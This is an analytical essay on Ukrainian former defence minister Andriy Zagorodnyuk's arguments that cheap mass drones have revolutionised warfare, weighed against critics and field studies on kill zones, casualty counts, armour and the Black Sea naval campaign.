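# Andriy Zagorodnyuk on mass drone warfare in Ukraine

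## Who Zagorodnyuk is and what he argues

Andriy Zagorodnyuk is a Ukrainian defence analyst who served as his country's defence minister in 2019–2020. He writes about the use of drones in Russia's war against Ukraine, which began in 2014 and became a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Drones had a supporting role in both armies at the start of that invasion, but both sides now build and lose them by the million. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) argues that weapons this cheap, accurate and numerous have changed how armies fight, and that countries that miss the change risk preparing for a kind of war that is no longer decisive.

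Zagorodnyuk came to defence from heavy industry. According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Andriy Zagorodnyuk*, he founded Discovery Drilling Equipment, chaired its board from 2005 to 2019, and ran the defence ministry's Reforms Project Office from 2015 to 2018. He now chairs the Centre for Defence Strategies, a Kyiv think tank he co-founded, and is a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. He also sits on the supervisory council of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation that works on unmanned systems. He knows the field from inside and is an advocate as well as an analyst. In articles and interviews, he regularly presses Western governments to share technology or to reform faster.

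The word "drone" covers machines that have little in common except that no pilot is on board. Reconnaissance drones find targets and guide other weapons to them. *How drones change everything, and nothing*, from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, describes two main families: small Chinese quadcopters such as the Mavic, which frontline units fly themselves, and larger Russian Orlans, which fly further and stay up longer. An FPV drone is a small craft that a pilot steers through its camera, usually straight into the target with an explosive on board. Soldiers can build one from off-the-shelf parts for a few hundred dollars. Most need a radio link, so electronic warfare (jamming or faking radio and navigation signals) can stop them. Fibre-optic drones avoid this problem because the pilot controls them through a thin cable that unspools as they fly. Mid-strike drones hit depots, command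 posts and air defences roughly 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front. Long-range attack drones go much deeper. The best known is the Shahed, an Iranian one-way design that Russia now builds and improves itself. Interceptor drones destroy other drones in the air.

### How his idea of victory changed

Zagorodnyuk's early wartime writing was mostly about how Ukraine could win, and his answer has since changed considerably. The Kyiv Independent's *Andriy Zagorodnyuk* page carries his analysis of Ukraine's successful counteroffensive of September 2022. *Ukraine’s Path to Victory*, an early essay for the American journal Foreign Affairs, was subtitled "How the Country Can Take Back All Its Territory". Drones became prominent in his commentary in October 2023, when he told the Guardian in *‘A New Form of Warfare’* (2023) that Ukraine had pioneered a new form of warfare with explosive sea drones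 costing $10,000 to $100,000 each.

In May 2024, Zagorodnyuk still sought a decisive win. *A Theory of Victory for Ukraine* (Zagorodnyuk and Cohen, 2024), written with the American strategist Eliot Cohen, urged the West to name "a decisive Ukrainian victory and Russian defeat" as its goal, in a line quoted by the Kyiv Post. The plan relied on firepower, chiefly long-range precision artillery. In a passage quoted in The Glittering Eye's *A Theory of Victory*, such strikes would "impose an unacceptable rate of attrition on Moscow" until Russia could not replace its men and equipment fast enough. This resembled at least the title of *Making Attrition Work* (Kofman, 2024), which had presented attrition as a viable theory of victory three months earlier. The Quincy Institute's *The New Theory of Ukrainian Victory Is the Same as the Old* (2024) agreed with Zagorodnyuk and Cohen that the West had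 no endgame, but called their alternative more dangerous than the drift it was meant to end.

A year later he had dropped both decisive victory and the reliance on attrition. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment published his paper *Ukraine’s New Theory of Victory Should be Strategic Neutralization*, which starts from the premise that Vladimir Putin regards the war as existential and will not stop. Deterrence works by threatening losses before an attack, so it does little against a ruler who has already attacked and accepted the losses. A ceasefire may never come. He therefore argues for strategic neutralization, in which Ukraine tries to make Russia's war unable to achieve its aims, even if it never formally ends, and builds a working country in the meantime.

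Zagorodnyuk's strategy is based on functional defeat, which leaves an enemy force in existence but unable to do its job. James Heappey, then Britain's armed forces minister, used the phrase in 2023 to describe Russia's Black Sea Fleet, which could no longer stop Ukraine from trading by sea. Zagorodnyuk wants to repeat that result on land, in the air, and in the cyber and information domains, and to keep up pressure in all of them at once. He would pair the military effort with information operations, so that Russian elites notice how little they are gaining from the war.

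Neutralization means attacking particular enemy functions, such as supply, coordination or fire support, only until they stop working, whereas attrition means destroying men and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them. Zagorodnyuk calls attrition "a holding pattern" that will wear down Ukrainian morale, the economy and Western patience. In a November 2025 podcast interview, One Decision's *How Ukraine’s Drone Warfare is Weakening Putin’s Army*, he said more bluntly that Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia and that killing Russians until they run out "is not our scenario".

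The two overlap more than this suggests. In his 2025 article, Zagorodnyuk argues that attrition should become part of a broader plan, and a drone that stops a supply run generally does so by destroying the truck. The article ends with Russia's leaders eventually asking whether the war is worth continuing, which is also what a strategist of attrition hopes for. The main difference is what counts as success. Zagorodnyuk is fairly candid that Ukraine has succeeded at sea but only partly on land, where functional defeat is "still a distant prospect", and that it faces a very difficult task in the air.

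By February 2026 he also found the borrowed term "functional defeat" too narrow, as he said in a discussion with three other Carnegie experts, *Is a Conflict-Ending Solution Even Possible in Ukraine?* (Ciaramella, Miller and colleagues, 2026). He now described neutralization as studying the enemy's system and building a defence it cannot get through, so that Russia in time "will simply run out of options to win". Failure alone may not end the fighting, however. Alexandra Prokopenko, a specialist on the Russian economy, said in the same discussion that the Kremlin believes it can outlast everyone else and that carrying on is easier for Putin than stopping. Zagorodnyuk's plan could work without an end to the war, but only if Ukraine and its backers sustain the effort for as long as Russia does.

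### The argument of 2026

Zagorodnyuk had already written in the neutralization article that a "military-technical revolution" was under way. In April 2026 he published a paper on that idea, extending his argument from how Ukraine might survive to how everyone will have to fight.

He defines a revolution in military affairs (RMA) as a structural shift in which new technology drives new operating concepts and doctrine, changes how a country generates and uses military power, and forces lasting changes in military organisation. New technology alone is not enough. Railways and the telegraph, he notes, transformed supply and command in the nineteenth century but left the basic logic of battle largely intact. He says a real revolution is under way when established doctrine stops producing the results it used to and armies that cling to it become "decisively noncompetitive".

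Zagorodnyuk's next step relies on the history of this idea. Soviet theorists of the 1970s and 1980s foresaw "reconnaissance-strike complexes", networks that would link sensors to precise conventional weapons and give whoever built them first an enormous advantage. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment adopted the idea and added doctrine and organisation. In the Gulf War of 1991, a US-led coalition crushed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours (Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth, 2026, *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution*).

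Western armies concluded that if one guided bomb could do the work of a great many unguided ones, a country could manage with fewer weapons and troops, provided each weapon was very good. In Zagorodnyuk's account, replacing mass with precision led over the following decades to smaller forces, smaller stockpiles and expensive systems that took years to develop. It also made ground operations depend on air superiority, meaning enough control of the air, at a given time and place, to operate without prohibitive enemy interference.

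Cheap drones undermine both parts of that model. Substituting precision for numbers made sense only while precision was scarce and expensive. Once commercial components and open-source software make it cheap, an army can have both, and a force with a few excellent weapons may run out of them before its opponent runs out of targets to send. The old doctrine also treated the sky as one domain, controlled by whoever beat the enemy's aircraft. In Ukraine the air has split into layers, so an air force can drive off enemy jets and still leave its own troops exposed to FPV drones in the lowest couple of hundred metres, which can stop a column just as surely as jets can.

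He lists several changes he already sees, starting with what he calls affordable precise mass, meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to build and use in very large numbers. The layered sky has curtailed manoeuvre, the moving and concentrating of ground forces to break through or get round an enemy, and has left small groups edging forward through a kill zone watched by drones. Networks such as Ukraine's Delta, which merges reports from drones, satellites and soldiers into a shared picture, account for much of the effectiveness that onlookers credit to the aircraft. Speed of adaptation has become a form of military strength. Autonomy is growing as well, though he warns against overrating it, since people still supply most of the intelligence in drone warfare. This RMA seems to him to help the defender, at least in its present phase, whereas earlier ones generally helped the attacker.

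### Three misconceptions and a quarrel with Rheinmetall

Zagorodnyuk disagrees with readers who think drones must replace everything else before they matter. He writes that earlier revolutions in military affairs did not make all older weapons redundant either, and that what counts is the change in the balance between weapons and in their roles. He had said in the podcast that "drones cannot replace fighter jets and drones cannot replace missiles." Ben Wallace, the former British defence secretary and one of the podcast's hosts that day, cautioned that the public sees a drone war because drones carry cameras, while armoured brigades and artillery fight off camera.

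Russia's own choices support the concession. Ukraine's president said Russian forces launched over 2,000 drones, 1,700 air bombs and 19 missiles in one week of September 2026 (Hyatt, 2026, *Russia launched more than 2,000 drones at Ukraine over past week*). Zagorodnyuk can fit those bombs into his theory because he counts glide bombs as another example of cheap precision. This extends the theory beyond drones but also makes it harder to refute, since almost any inexpensive guided weapon now counts in its favour.

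A second mistake, in his view, is to treat today's drones as the end point. He compares them to early muskets and expects their successors to be more sophisticated and often more expensive. Events since April 2026 have supported this prediction. Rushton (2026), in *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*, described Russia's escalating use of jet-powered Shahed-type drones in August. In September, Volodymyr Zelensky said that most of that week's drones were jet-powered and could reach 600 kilometres an hour. But the case against the Gulf War model rests on drones' low cost, and each step towards jet engines and better guidance removes some of that advantage.

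Zagorodnyuk says the most persistent misconception about drones is that they are a "poor man's airpower", which Ukraine uses because it lacks a proper air force. He admits that this is largely correct as history. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Warsaw-based Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), describes drones as a potential way for Kyiv to offset Russia's superiority in conventional firepower, particularly artillery. One of Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees put the Russian artillery advantage at four to one or more and said it drove soldiers to strap grenades to small drones. But the reason Ukraine turned to drones doesn't determine how useful they are. Russia had the bigger air force and more guns, and it adopted the same weapons on the same scale. Zagorodnyuk also points to Iran, whose Shahed-type drones have troubled well-funded US and Gulf forces. Neither case shows how drones would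 fare against an army that had both strong airpower and cheap defences of its own.

The same disagreement surfaced in public in March 2026, when Armin Papperger, chief executive of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, disparaged Ukraine's drone innovation. In Zagorodnyuk's paraphrase, Papperger dismissed the work as simplistic or improvised. Zagorodnyuk and Ukrainian frontline officers reply that many of the drones are simple by design, and that their effect comes from numbers, the network that finds the target, and constant modification. A traditional manufacturer may be right that the aircraft itself involves little engineering, but Zagorodnyuk is judging the whole system, in which the aircraft performs only the last step. Neither man is disinterested, and Zagorodnyuk's praise of simplicity will apply less over time if he is right that drones are growing more complex.

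### Is it a revolution?

Others besides Zagorodnyuk use the word. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine is leading a military revolution but needs more Western support* places Ukraine at the centre of a revolution in military affairs (RMA), and Hoffman and colleagues go further than he does. They distinguish an RMA, which is confined to the military, from a military revolution, which also remakes states and societies. Some historians count only five military revolutions in the West since the seventeenth century. A change counts as one only if it has four elements, which the Pentagon analyst Andrew Krepinevich set out in 1992: new technology, its integration into networks of systems, new ways of operating, and adapted organisations. Hoffman and colleagues find all four in Ukraine.

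Their evidence shows the breadth of the change better than its depth. They reviewed published material and interviewed ten specialists, a sample they acknowledge is small. They collect examples under each of Krepinevich's four headings, including the separate drone branch that Ukraine created in 2024 and the crowdfunding that nine of the ten interviewees thought had helped units get drones. But they set no threshold for passing the test, and nearly any long war with a lot of innovation would provide some examples under all four headings.

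Tourret (2025), in *Design, Destroy, Dominate*, a paper for the French institute Ifri, requires further changes in how armies organise themselves and think, down to their definition of war and theory of victory, and in how societies produce and mobilise. Tourret believes "dronization" meets these conditions and compares it to the motorisation of armies in the twentieth century, but denies that the drone is a miracle weapon. Zagorodnyuk changed his own theory of victory from decisive victory to neutralization under battlefield pressure, which is a small piece of evidence for Tourret's view.

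An essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argues that small drones have not affected strategic outcomes, dramatically reshaped force structures, or made conventional armies obsolete. Zagorodnyuk never claimed that they had made armies obsolete, but the objection about outcomes is sound. Meduza, though generally impressed by drones, concludes that they have not changed the fundamental dynamics of combat and may simply prolong a stalemate. Tourret dates the positional war to autumn 2022, whereas FPV drones became the dominant strike weapon only during 2023, so they cannot have caused the deadlock, though they may well be sustaining it. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, accepts that there has been a tactical revolution but doubts that it will prove decisive, because counter-drone measures are developing quickly.

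Historians also warn against judging new weapons too quickly. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the scholar Stephen Biddle, who in 2004 listed six inventions whose effect on war contemporaries had overestimated, from dynamite and the machine gun to the atom bomb. The atom bomb's inclusion shows how much such judgments depend on definitions, since other historians count nuclear weapons among the five great military revolutions, and Zagorodnyuk also treats the nuclear age as a profound change. The same article says that a revolution in military affairs (RMA) greatly raises a force's effectiveness relative to a specific adversary. The coalition had such an advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, but in Ukraine both sides have drones and neither has gained a lasting advantage.

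Contributors to War on the Rocks, revising some of their own earlier views, borrow the historian Jeremy Black's argument that cavalry dominated medieval battlefields because the institutions that once produced good infantry had collapsed. They suggest that drones might likewise look dominant because the armies facing them manoeuvre badly. To answer this, Zagorodnyuk would need an example of a well-trained force, with working air support and electronic warfare, that tried to manoeuvre through massed drones and failed, and there has been no such case in the war in Ukraine.

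Casualty figures cannot show the change in doctrine that Zagorodnyuk's own definition requires, because a weapon can do most of the killing while doctrine stays the same. He writes that drone units, with 20 percent of Ukraine's personnel, inflict over 80 percent of enemy casualties. The President of Ukraine (2026) gives a similar share for a different measure, enemy targets destroyed, and Tourret estimates 60 to 70 percent of all losses. Any of these figures would make drones the main weapon of the war.

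His definition best fits the two armies doing the fighting. Russia has largely stopped attacking in large formations, Ukraine has built a new branch of its forces, and both use drones for nearly every task. Nobody can know in the middle of a war whether these changes will last, and Zagorodnyuk says that only the future will settle the label. There is less evidence of such change in other armies. Wallace complained in the podcast that NATO talks about drones but still organises itself into the same divisions, brigades and platoons. Zagorodnyuk sees this as a failure to adapt, but a sceptic could as easily see it as a sign that no revolution has reached those armies. Zagorodnyuk insists that they cannot wait for a consensus before acting. Tourret, who accepts the revolution, thinks Europe can move more deliberately, as a second mover that picks the best solutions and avoids the early mistakes.

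## The front line under constant drone surveillance

Along the front line, which is about 1,200 kilometres long, armies that once attacked in columns now often send a few men at a time. This is Zagorodnyuk's best evidence that doctrine has changed. He attributes the smaller attacks mainly to the network that finds targets, and secondarily to the drones that hit them.

### From detection to strike

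Before an FPV drone takes off, reconnaissance drones watch the ground while acoustic sensors, radio intercepts, satellites and soldiers in forward positions pick up other signs of movement. The Delta system puts these reports on a shared map. Volunteers and military technologists began adapting the ideas behind it in 2014, and its use grew rapidly after 2022, once broadband internet reached even remote parts of the front. According to Zagorodnyuk, data now moves fast enough for a strike to follow a detection within minutes, sometimes seconds. Because other equipment has already found the target, the FPV drone can be simple and its short flight time matters less.

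Armies have traditionally tried to break through by gathering tanks, infantry and artillery at one point faster than the enemy could respond. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a field study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Watling (2025) explains why this now tends to fail. Defenders see the force assembling and have time to mine its route. Precision weapons knock out essential equipment, such as the engineering vehicles that clear obstacles, before it reaches the front. Neighbouring units can join the defence without moving, because their drones and guns reach across unit boundaries. Any attackers who get through still need fuel and ammunition, and their supply trucks are easier to hit than the troops doing the fighting. The attack slows, which gives the defenders time to recover.

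In his 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper on neutralization, Zagorodnyuk summarized this as "mobility equals vulnerability". The phrase oversimplifies a little, since standing still protects only those the enemy cannot find. FPV pilots have to stay in one place while they fly, and each army hunts the other's pilots. Gun crews dig their howitzers into tree lines behind mesh screens, check for drones overhead, and rarely fire more than ten rounds at a time. Watling found that artillery can survive quite well with these precautions.

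### What control of the upper air still buys

NATO's rule is to win air superiority before moving ground forces. Zagorodnyuk told One Decision that this rule is in the first chapter of the alliance's warfighting document. He calls air superiority "band-limited" because small drones can stop a column even after an air force has beaten the enemy's jets. He means that air superiority gives an advantage at certain heights and for certain periods but no longer makes the ground below safe.

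The rule is therefore incomplete, though not wrong. A commander would also have to clear the lowest few hundred metres over the troops about to move. Ukrainian brigades already divide the sky in roughly this way. In Watling's account, they use FPV drones against slow reconnaissance drones, radar-guided interceptor drones against higher-flying attack drones, and jamming and gun turrets against FPVs. They keep shoulder-launched missiles for helicopters and cruise missiles, and their larger air defences for jets.

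Neither side controls the upper air, so the war has not tested how much a dominant air force could do about the drones. Zagorodnyuk's history suggests that it could do a good deal. He writes that the war could have looked very different if Russia had gained control of the air in 2022 and used it to support its troops, and he counts preventing this among Ukraine's most critical early achievements. A NATO air force able to fly freely over the front could at least bomb command posts, depots and drone crews, which Russian pilots can usually attack only from a distance.

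### Tanks, cages and nets

In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), Ukrainian platoon commander Valentyn Bohdanov says tanks once traded blows like boxers. His own T-72, captured from the Russians, now sits under webbing near the front and is used as artillery. Russian tanks have also become rarer. Watling reports that Ukrainian surveillance detected only 23 within 70 kilometres of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the trend, because May 2023 was the eve of a big Ukrainian offensive in the south and surveillance misses well-hidden tanks. Russia has since used more armour again, but in deliberate attacks rather than routinely.

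The tanks that do go forward often carry improvised-looking cages and spikes to keep drones away from the armour. Zagorodnyuk explained in the podcast that about 90 percent of the FPV drones attacking tanks carry at most a kilogram of explosive, and often only a few hundred grams. A charge that small needs to go off against the armour, so a barrier that stops the drone even half a metre away gives the tank a chance of surviving. Nets over roads work the same way. The explosion tears the net, but the people underneath may survive.

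Added armour makes vehicles less mobile. Russian crews built "turtle tanks", with so much of it that the turret can hardly turn. Ukrainian soldiers consider these highly counterproductive and prefer to hang the protection from the turret so that both turn together. With suitable modifications, Watling writes, an armoured vehicle can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and still be repairable. He observed a platoon that had operated four captured tanks for over a year, although its crews expected between two and twelve hits in every operation. Ukrainian commanders now care a great deal about quick repairs, and generally find Western tanks too heavy and too hard to fix.

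Official tallies of drone hits are hard to convert into losses because a tank may survive a dozen hits. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 62,000 drone hits on light vehicles and 29,000 on heavy ones in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Watling cites Ukrainian analysts who estimate that drones destroyed about half as many Russian artillery guns as Ukraine publicly claims, because the Russians recover and repair many damaged ones.

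Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told Reuters that it is too soon to write off tanks, which both armies still use in towns and in poor weather. He expects some new technology to make manoeuvre possible again.

### How deep the kill zone is

In June 2025 Zagorodnyuk wrote that Ukraine had created a kill zone at least 20 kilometres deep, a high estimate for the time. Two months later the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) cited Ukrainian sources who put the zone at 10 kilometres or more, up from between 500 metres and two kilometres in 2024. The estimates may differ partly because Zagorodnyuk was describing the danger to Russian troops, while the Ukrainian sources were describing the danger to Ukrainian troops.

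Later estimates have come close to Zagorodnyuk's. In October 2025, Watling described a Ukrainian "attrition belt" of about 30 kilometres. The American institute's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (May 2026) gave a range of 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line. Myre's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) reported a band of 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres).

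The danger varies widely across that depth. According to Ukrainian military data that Watling reviewed, most FPV kills happen within three kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions, on either side. A soldier near Kostiantynivka told reporters that a vehicle within five kilometres of the front is as "good as finished", and one within ten is in danger. Zagorodnyuk's claim that Russians find it nearly impossible to move equipment or even small infantry groups without being struck fits the innermost part of the zone much better than the whole 20 kilometres.

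### Who counts the casualties

Zagorodnyuk says drone units cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties but does not explain how he arrived at that figure. The nearest official figures come from a government scheme that rewards units for successful strikes. Crews record each strike on video in Delta, and a fund under the Ministry of Digital Transformation checks it, according to *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Units earn points for confirmed hits and can spend them on drones and other gear in an online shop. Under the scheme, 30,246 Russians were confirmed killed or wounded in August 2026.

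Video is much better evidence than a gunner's guess about where a shell landed. But the government that publishes the total is also fighting the war, and the units that submit the videos benefit from them, as the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes. The official percentage also covers targets of every kind, not just people. The President of Ukraine said drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, and fewer than 240,000 of those strikes were against people. The rest hit vehicles, other drones and other targets. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reported that the ministry's estimate had risen to about 90 percent of targets by July 2026.

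Any percentage also needs a reliable total, including soldiers killed off camera by shells and mines. Drone crews film nearly everything they do, so the count favours them. Ukraine planned in January to extend the points to snipers, army aviation and air defence, which may reduce this bias slightly.

Evidence from outside the points scheme still supports the main claim. Reuters cites a February 2026 report by the French institute Ifri, which found that drones' share of casualties rose from less than 10 percent in 2022 to as much as 80 percent in 2025. The Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov, citing a medical facility near Pokrovsk whose doctors earn no points under the scheme, attributed 70 percent of injuries among Ukrainian soldiers and civilians there to FPV attacks along roads. Drones very probably cause most casualties on both sides, but 80 percent is Ifri's upper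 limit, whereas Zagorodnyuk uses it as a minimum.

Even if the 80 percent share is accurate, it would overstate what drone units achieve by themselves. Russian soldiers cross open ground, where drones can find them, partly because Ukrainian infantry hold the positions ahead. Senior officers in Ukraine's drone regiments also told Watling that they use FPVs very inefficiently because they lack other weapons, so some of the 80 percent reflects that shortage.

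### Whether drones favour the defender

Russia's results in 2025 seem to support Zagorodnyuk's view that drones, for now, favour the defender. Re: Russia, an analytical website, estimates that Russian forces took no more than 4,000 to 5,000 square kilometres that year, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, and lost roughly 100 men killed or wounded per square kilometre. It attributes the deadlock to drones' near-total control of the air at low altitude, which makes it almost impossible for either side to concentrate large forces unseen.

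But defenders also have to move, to bring in food, ammunition and relief troops and to carry out the wounded. In 2025 Russian drone crews attacked this traffic. Military writers call this method battlefield air interdiction when aircraft do it. The crews attacked the highway between Dobropillya and Kramatorsk, 25 to 54 kilometres behind the front, so persistently that Ukraine temporarily closed stretches of it to civilians in July. Near Pokrovsk, drones hit two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one of the last two supply routes. One soldier said his comrades walked up to 14 kilometres with supplies because driving was "virtually suicidal".

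Russian infantry used the gaps this opened. Watling describes groups of two to five men who hold thermal sheeting away from their bodies to hide their heat. Each man hangs a radio round his neck, and a torch between his legs so he can see his feet, while a command post watches by drone and tells him where to go. These groups test the defences, get among the Ukrainian positions and disrupt Ukrainian supplies. They also draw Ukrainian surveillance towards Ukraine's own front line, where Russian crews can find and attack the pilots. When the weather turns bad and enough drones are out of action, more Russians rush forward on motorbikes and buggies, and sometimes in armoured vehicles.

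The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that Russia's attacks on supply routes probably enabled its advances towards Pokrovsk and later near Hulyaipole. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that Russia occupied 31 to 34 percent more territory in 2025 than in 2024, while its casualties fell from 430,000 to 418,000. Drones can help an attacker who accepts slow progress and heavy losses, but Pokrovsk took 22 months to fall, and its capture led to no breakthrough.

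The advantage then shifted towards Ukraine. By August 2025, Ukraine had begun hunting the pilots of Rubikon, Russia's elite drone organisation. In the first four months of 2026, Russia advanced an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day, excluding areas it had only infiltrated, compared with 9.76 a year earlier. In March 2026, Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions near Oleksandrivka. The institute had considered it impossible in 2025 to bring such vehicles even close to the Russian kill zone. It credits better planning, strikes on Russian supply lines and air defences, and temporary control of the low-altitude airspace over the attack. It says that neither army can yet manoeuvre on a larger scale.

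These gains are hard to measure when the two sides' positions are mixed together. For April 2026, the institute recorded a net Russian loss of 116 square kilometres, while the Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState recorded a Russian gain of 141, according to the Kyiv Independent.

Watling's study describes how the better Ukrainian units attack under drone surveillance, in operations that usually take five to ten days. The units first wear down the enemy's reconnaissance drones and survey the sector with their own. They then cut the sector off by striking the guns and drone crews that support it and dropping mines on its supply routes. After hitting the defenders' positions, they keep FPVs overhead so that nobody can move safely. The assault itself starts with heavy jamming and shelling, preferably in bad weather. The jamming also hampers Ukraine's own FPVs, so unguided artillery is especially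 useful at that point. Tanks and armoured carriers then bring up the infantry to clear the trenches, and fresh troops dig new positions.

Ukrainian officers estimate that successful attacks of this kind lose about 5 percent of the force in good terrain and 10 percent in bad, while failed assaults without the method lose up to 50 percent. The estimates come from two commanders who developed the tactics, and they exaggerate the benefit by comparing successes with failures. Still, the attacks support the suspicion among War on the Rocks contributors that drones appear dominant partly because of poor manoeuvre. Drones make movement dangerous for whichever side has lost control of the air at low altitude. This usually favours defenders because attackers have to move more, but defenders lose that advantage when the enemy can cut their supplies.

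### What infantry still have to do

Zagorodnyuk thinks drones cannot hold the line without soldiers. Kevliuk, Favorska and Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *Rethinking Ukraine's Manpower Challenge*, call infantry "indispensable" but argue that how they fight matters more than how many there are. Their example is Kupyansk, where in late 2025 Ukraine halted and reversed a Russian offensive with drones, artillery and other long-range fire while keeping few soldiers at the point of contact. They also cite Ukrainian military officials who think robots in combat units could cut losses by about 30 percent.

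Infantry still have to occupy trenches, search them and notice enemy soldiers who have crept past. Watling describes the best Ukrainian sections as having a commander and two teams of three. When they clear a trench, one soldier covers the way ahead, another throws grenades and a third watches the sky. He considers infantry the core of any effective Ukrainian force and thinks Ukraine has relied on drones to make up for too few recruits. This left its line thin enough to infiltrate and made Russia's task simpler by narrowing the range of weapons in use.

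The two studies therefore recommend different remedies. Kevliuk and colleagues say that Ukraine has enough people of military age and that better doctrine, equipment and conditions would attract and keep them. They point to units that recruit well despite dangerous work. Watling also wants better training, but says that Ukraine needs many more recruits soon, because units cannot train properly while every new soldier goes straight to fill a gap. The Russian infiltrations of 2025 support Watling's view that the need is urgent, because even under a better operating concept, an empty stretch of trench has nobody to watch it. Kupyansk shows that Ukraine may still need fewer soldiers than older doctrine would suggest.

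Robots are already taking over some of the most dangerous journeys. Ukraine's ground drones carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, including supply runs and evacuations. Even so, the chief doctor of a military hospital in Kharkiv told Reuters that evacuating the wounded now takes more than three days on average, and that one soldier arrived after wearing a tourniquet for over two months. He warned Ukraine's allies to forget about the "golden hour" in which surgeons hope to reach a casualty.

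Zagorodnyuk expects that Russia would attack NATO's eastern flank with infiltrating groups and large numbers of drones. He writes that regional exercises and war games in 2025 revealed "a shocking lack of preparedness", but he neither names nor describes them, so they add little to his argument. Watling is more cautious about applying Ukraine's experience to NATO. NATO is preparing its first-line troops to retake ground from Russia, and he doubts that they should automatically copy Ukrainian units that are holding a long line with whatever they have. He would rather they learned from the few units that have made attacks work again. A single company attacking this way would probably need a battalion's worth of drone crews, gunners, jammers and other support.

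## Cheap drones against costly ships, air defences and supply lines

Most drones in Ukraine attack soldiers and vehicles a few kilometres away, but Zagorodnyuk applies his economic argument more widely. He thinks affordable precise mass has also changed each side's chances of success at sea, in air defence and far behind the front, wherever one side depends on a small number of expensive systems.

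### Why accuracy became cheap

The phrase extends "precise mass", a term used by Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) write in *Stealth and Scale* that less than 20 percent of bombs in the Second World War fell within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) of their targets. The guided bombs of the Gulf War largely solved that problem, but only for a country that could also afford satellites to find targets, aircraft to reach them, and the training to make everything work together. Two decades later, the United States still had a near-monopoly on long-range precision strikes. Since then, manufacturing has improved, knowledge of guidance has spread, and commercial satellites have become widely accessible. Even the Houthis in Yemen can now attack ships with Iranian-designed drones.

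Small drones also lack some of the parts that made guided weapons expensive. An FPV drone needs no sophisticated seeker because its pilot recognises the target through a cheap camera. A basic Shahed-type drone flies to a destination its crew enters before launch.

Zagorodnyuk writes that Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, or about 11,000 a day. For comparison, the United States built around 300,000 military aircraft during the Second World War. The 4 million figure is uncertain, because Horowitz and Schwartz gave the same number in December 2024 for Ukraine's annual production capacity. Zagorodnyuk also says the vast majority were small FPV drones, so the total is a poor guide to how many could reach a ship or a distant depot.

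### The Black Sea

Zagorodnyuk's model case is the naval war. In 2023 he praised Ukraine's sea drones to the Guardian, saying they were attacking ships worth hundreds of millions. These drones are small unmanned boats full of explosives, which remote pilots steer into ships' hulls.

Ukraine had almost no fleet when the full-scale invasion began. Frolova and Yakymiak (2026) estimate in *The Changing Military Balance in the Black Sea* that Russia then controlled about 90 percent of the waters north of a line from the Danube Delta to Crimea. Ukraine first did serious damage with missiles, sinking the Russian flagship, the cruiser Moskva, with two Neptunes in April 2022 (Irish Times, 2025). That loss left Russia with only one uncontested strip of those northern waters, 10 to 15 kilometres wide, off Crimea's western coast.

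Sea drones then made it dangerous for the fleet to stay in Crimea. RUSI's *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine's Success in the Black Sea* credits them with destroying a landing ship, a missile corvette, a patrol ship, a minesweeper and several smaller craft. It says failed attacks and the threat of attack also helped drive the Russians away. By March 2024 most of the fleet had withdrawn to Novorossiysk, on Russia's coast. Newer sea drones crossed nearly 500 miles (800 kilometres) of water to reach it there, according to Defense One (2024).

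Naval drones cost far less than the ships they sink on any estimate, though the comparison is less tidy than Zagorodnyuk's summary. Ukraine valued the patrol ship Sergey Kotov, which it sank in March 2024, at $65 million. GZERO Media put the drone that destroyed it at about $250,000, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $50,000 naval drones are hunting Russia's Black Sea fleet* (2025) gives a much lower price for naval drones. At the higher price, the ship was worth 260 times as much as one drone and 26 times as much as ten. But $65 million is well short of the "hundreds of millions" in Zagorodnyuk's summary, and missiles sank the fleet's most famous ship, the Moskva.

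In 2023 Sidharth Kaushal, a sea power specialist at RUSI, had reasonable doubts about calling this a functional defeat. In Business Insider's *Russia has 'clearly lost its control' over the Black Sea*, he explained that much of the fleet had also gone to Novorossiysk the previous winter, so he wanted to see whether the move was permanent. The fleet has not returned. In April 2026 Frolova and Yakymiak estimated that seven of its twelve landing ships were destroyed, disabled or under long repair, and that the fleet could operate freely in only about a quarter of the Black Sea theatre. They build on Zagorodnyuk's own concept of strategic neutralization, so they are sympathetic to his argument. But they also report that the fleet's capacity for long-range missile strikes has fallen by only a quarter, and its ships can fire those missiles at Ukraine from far away.

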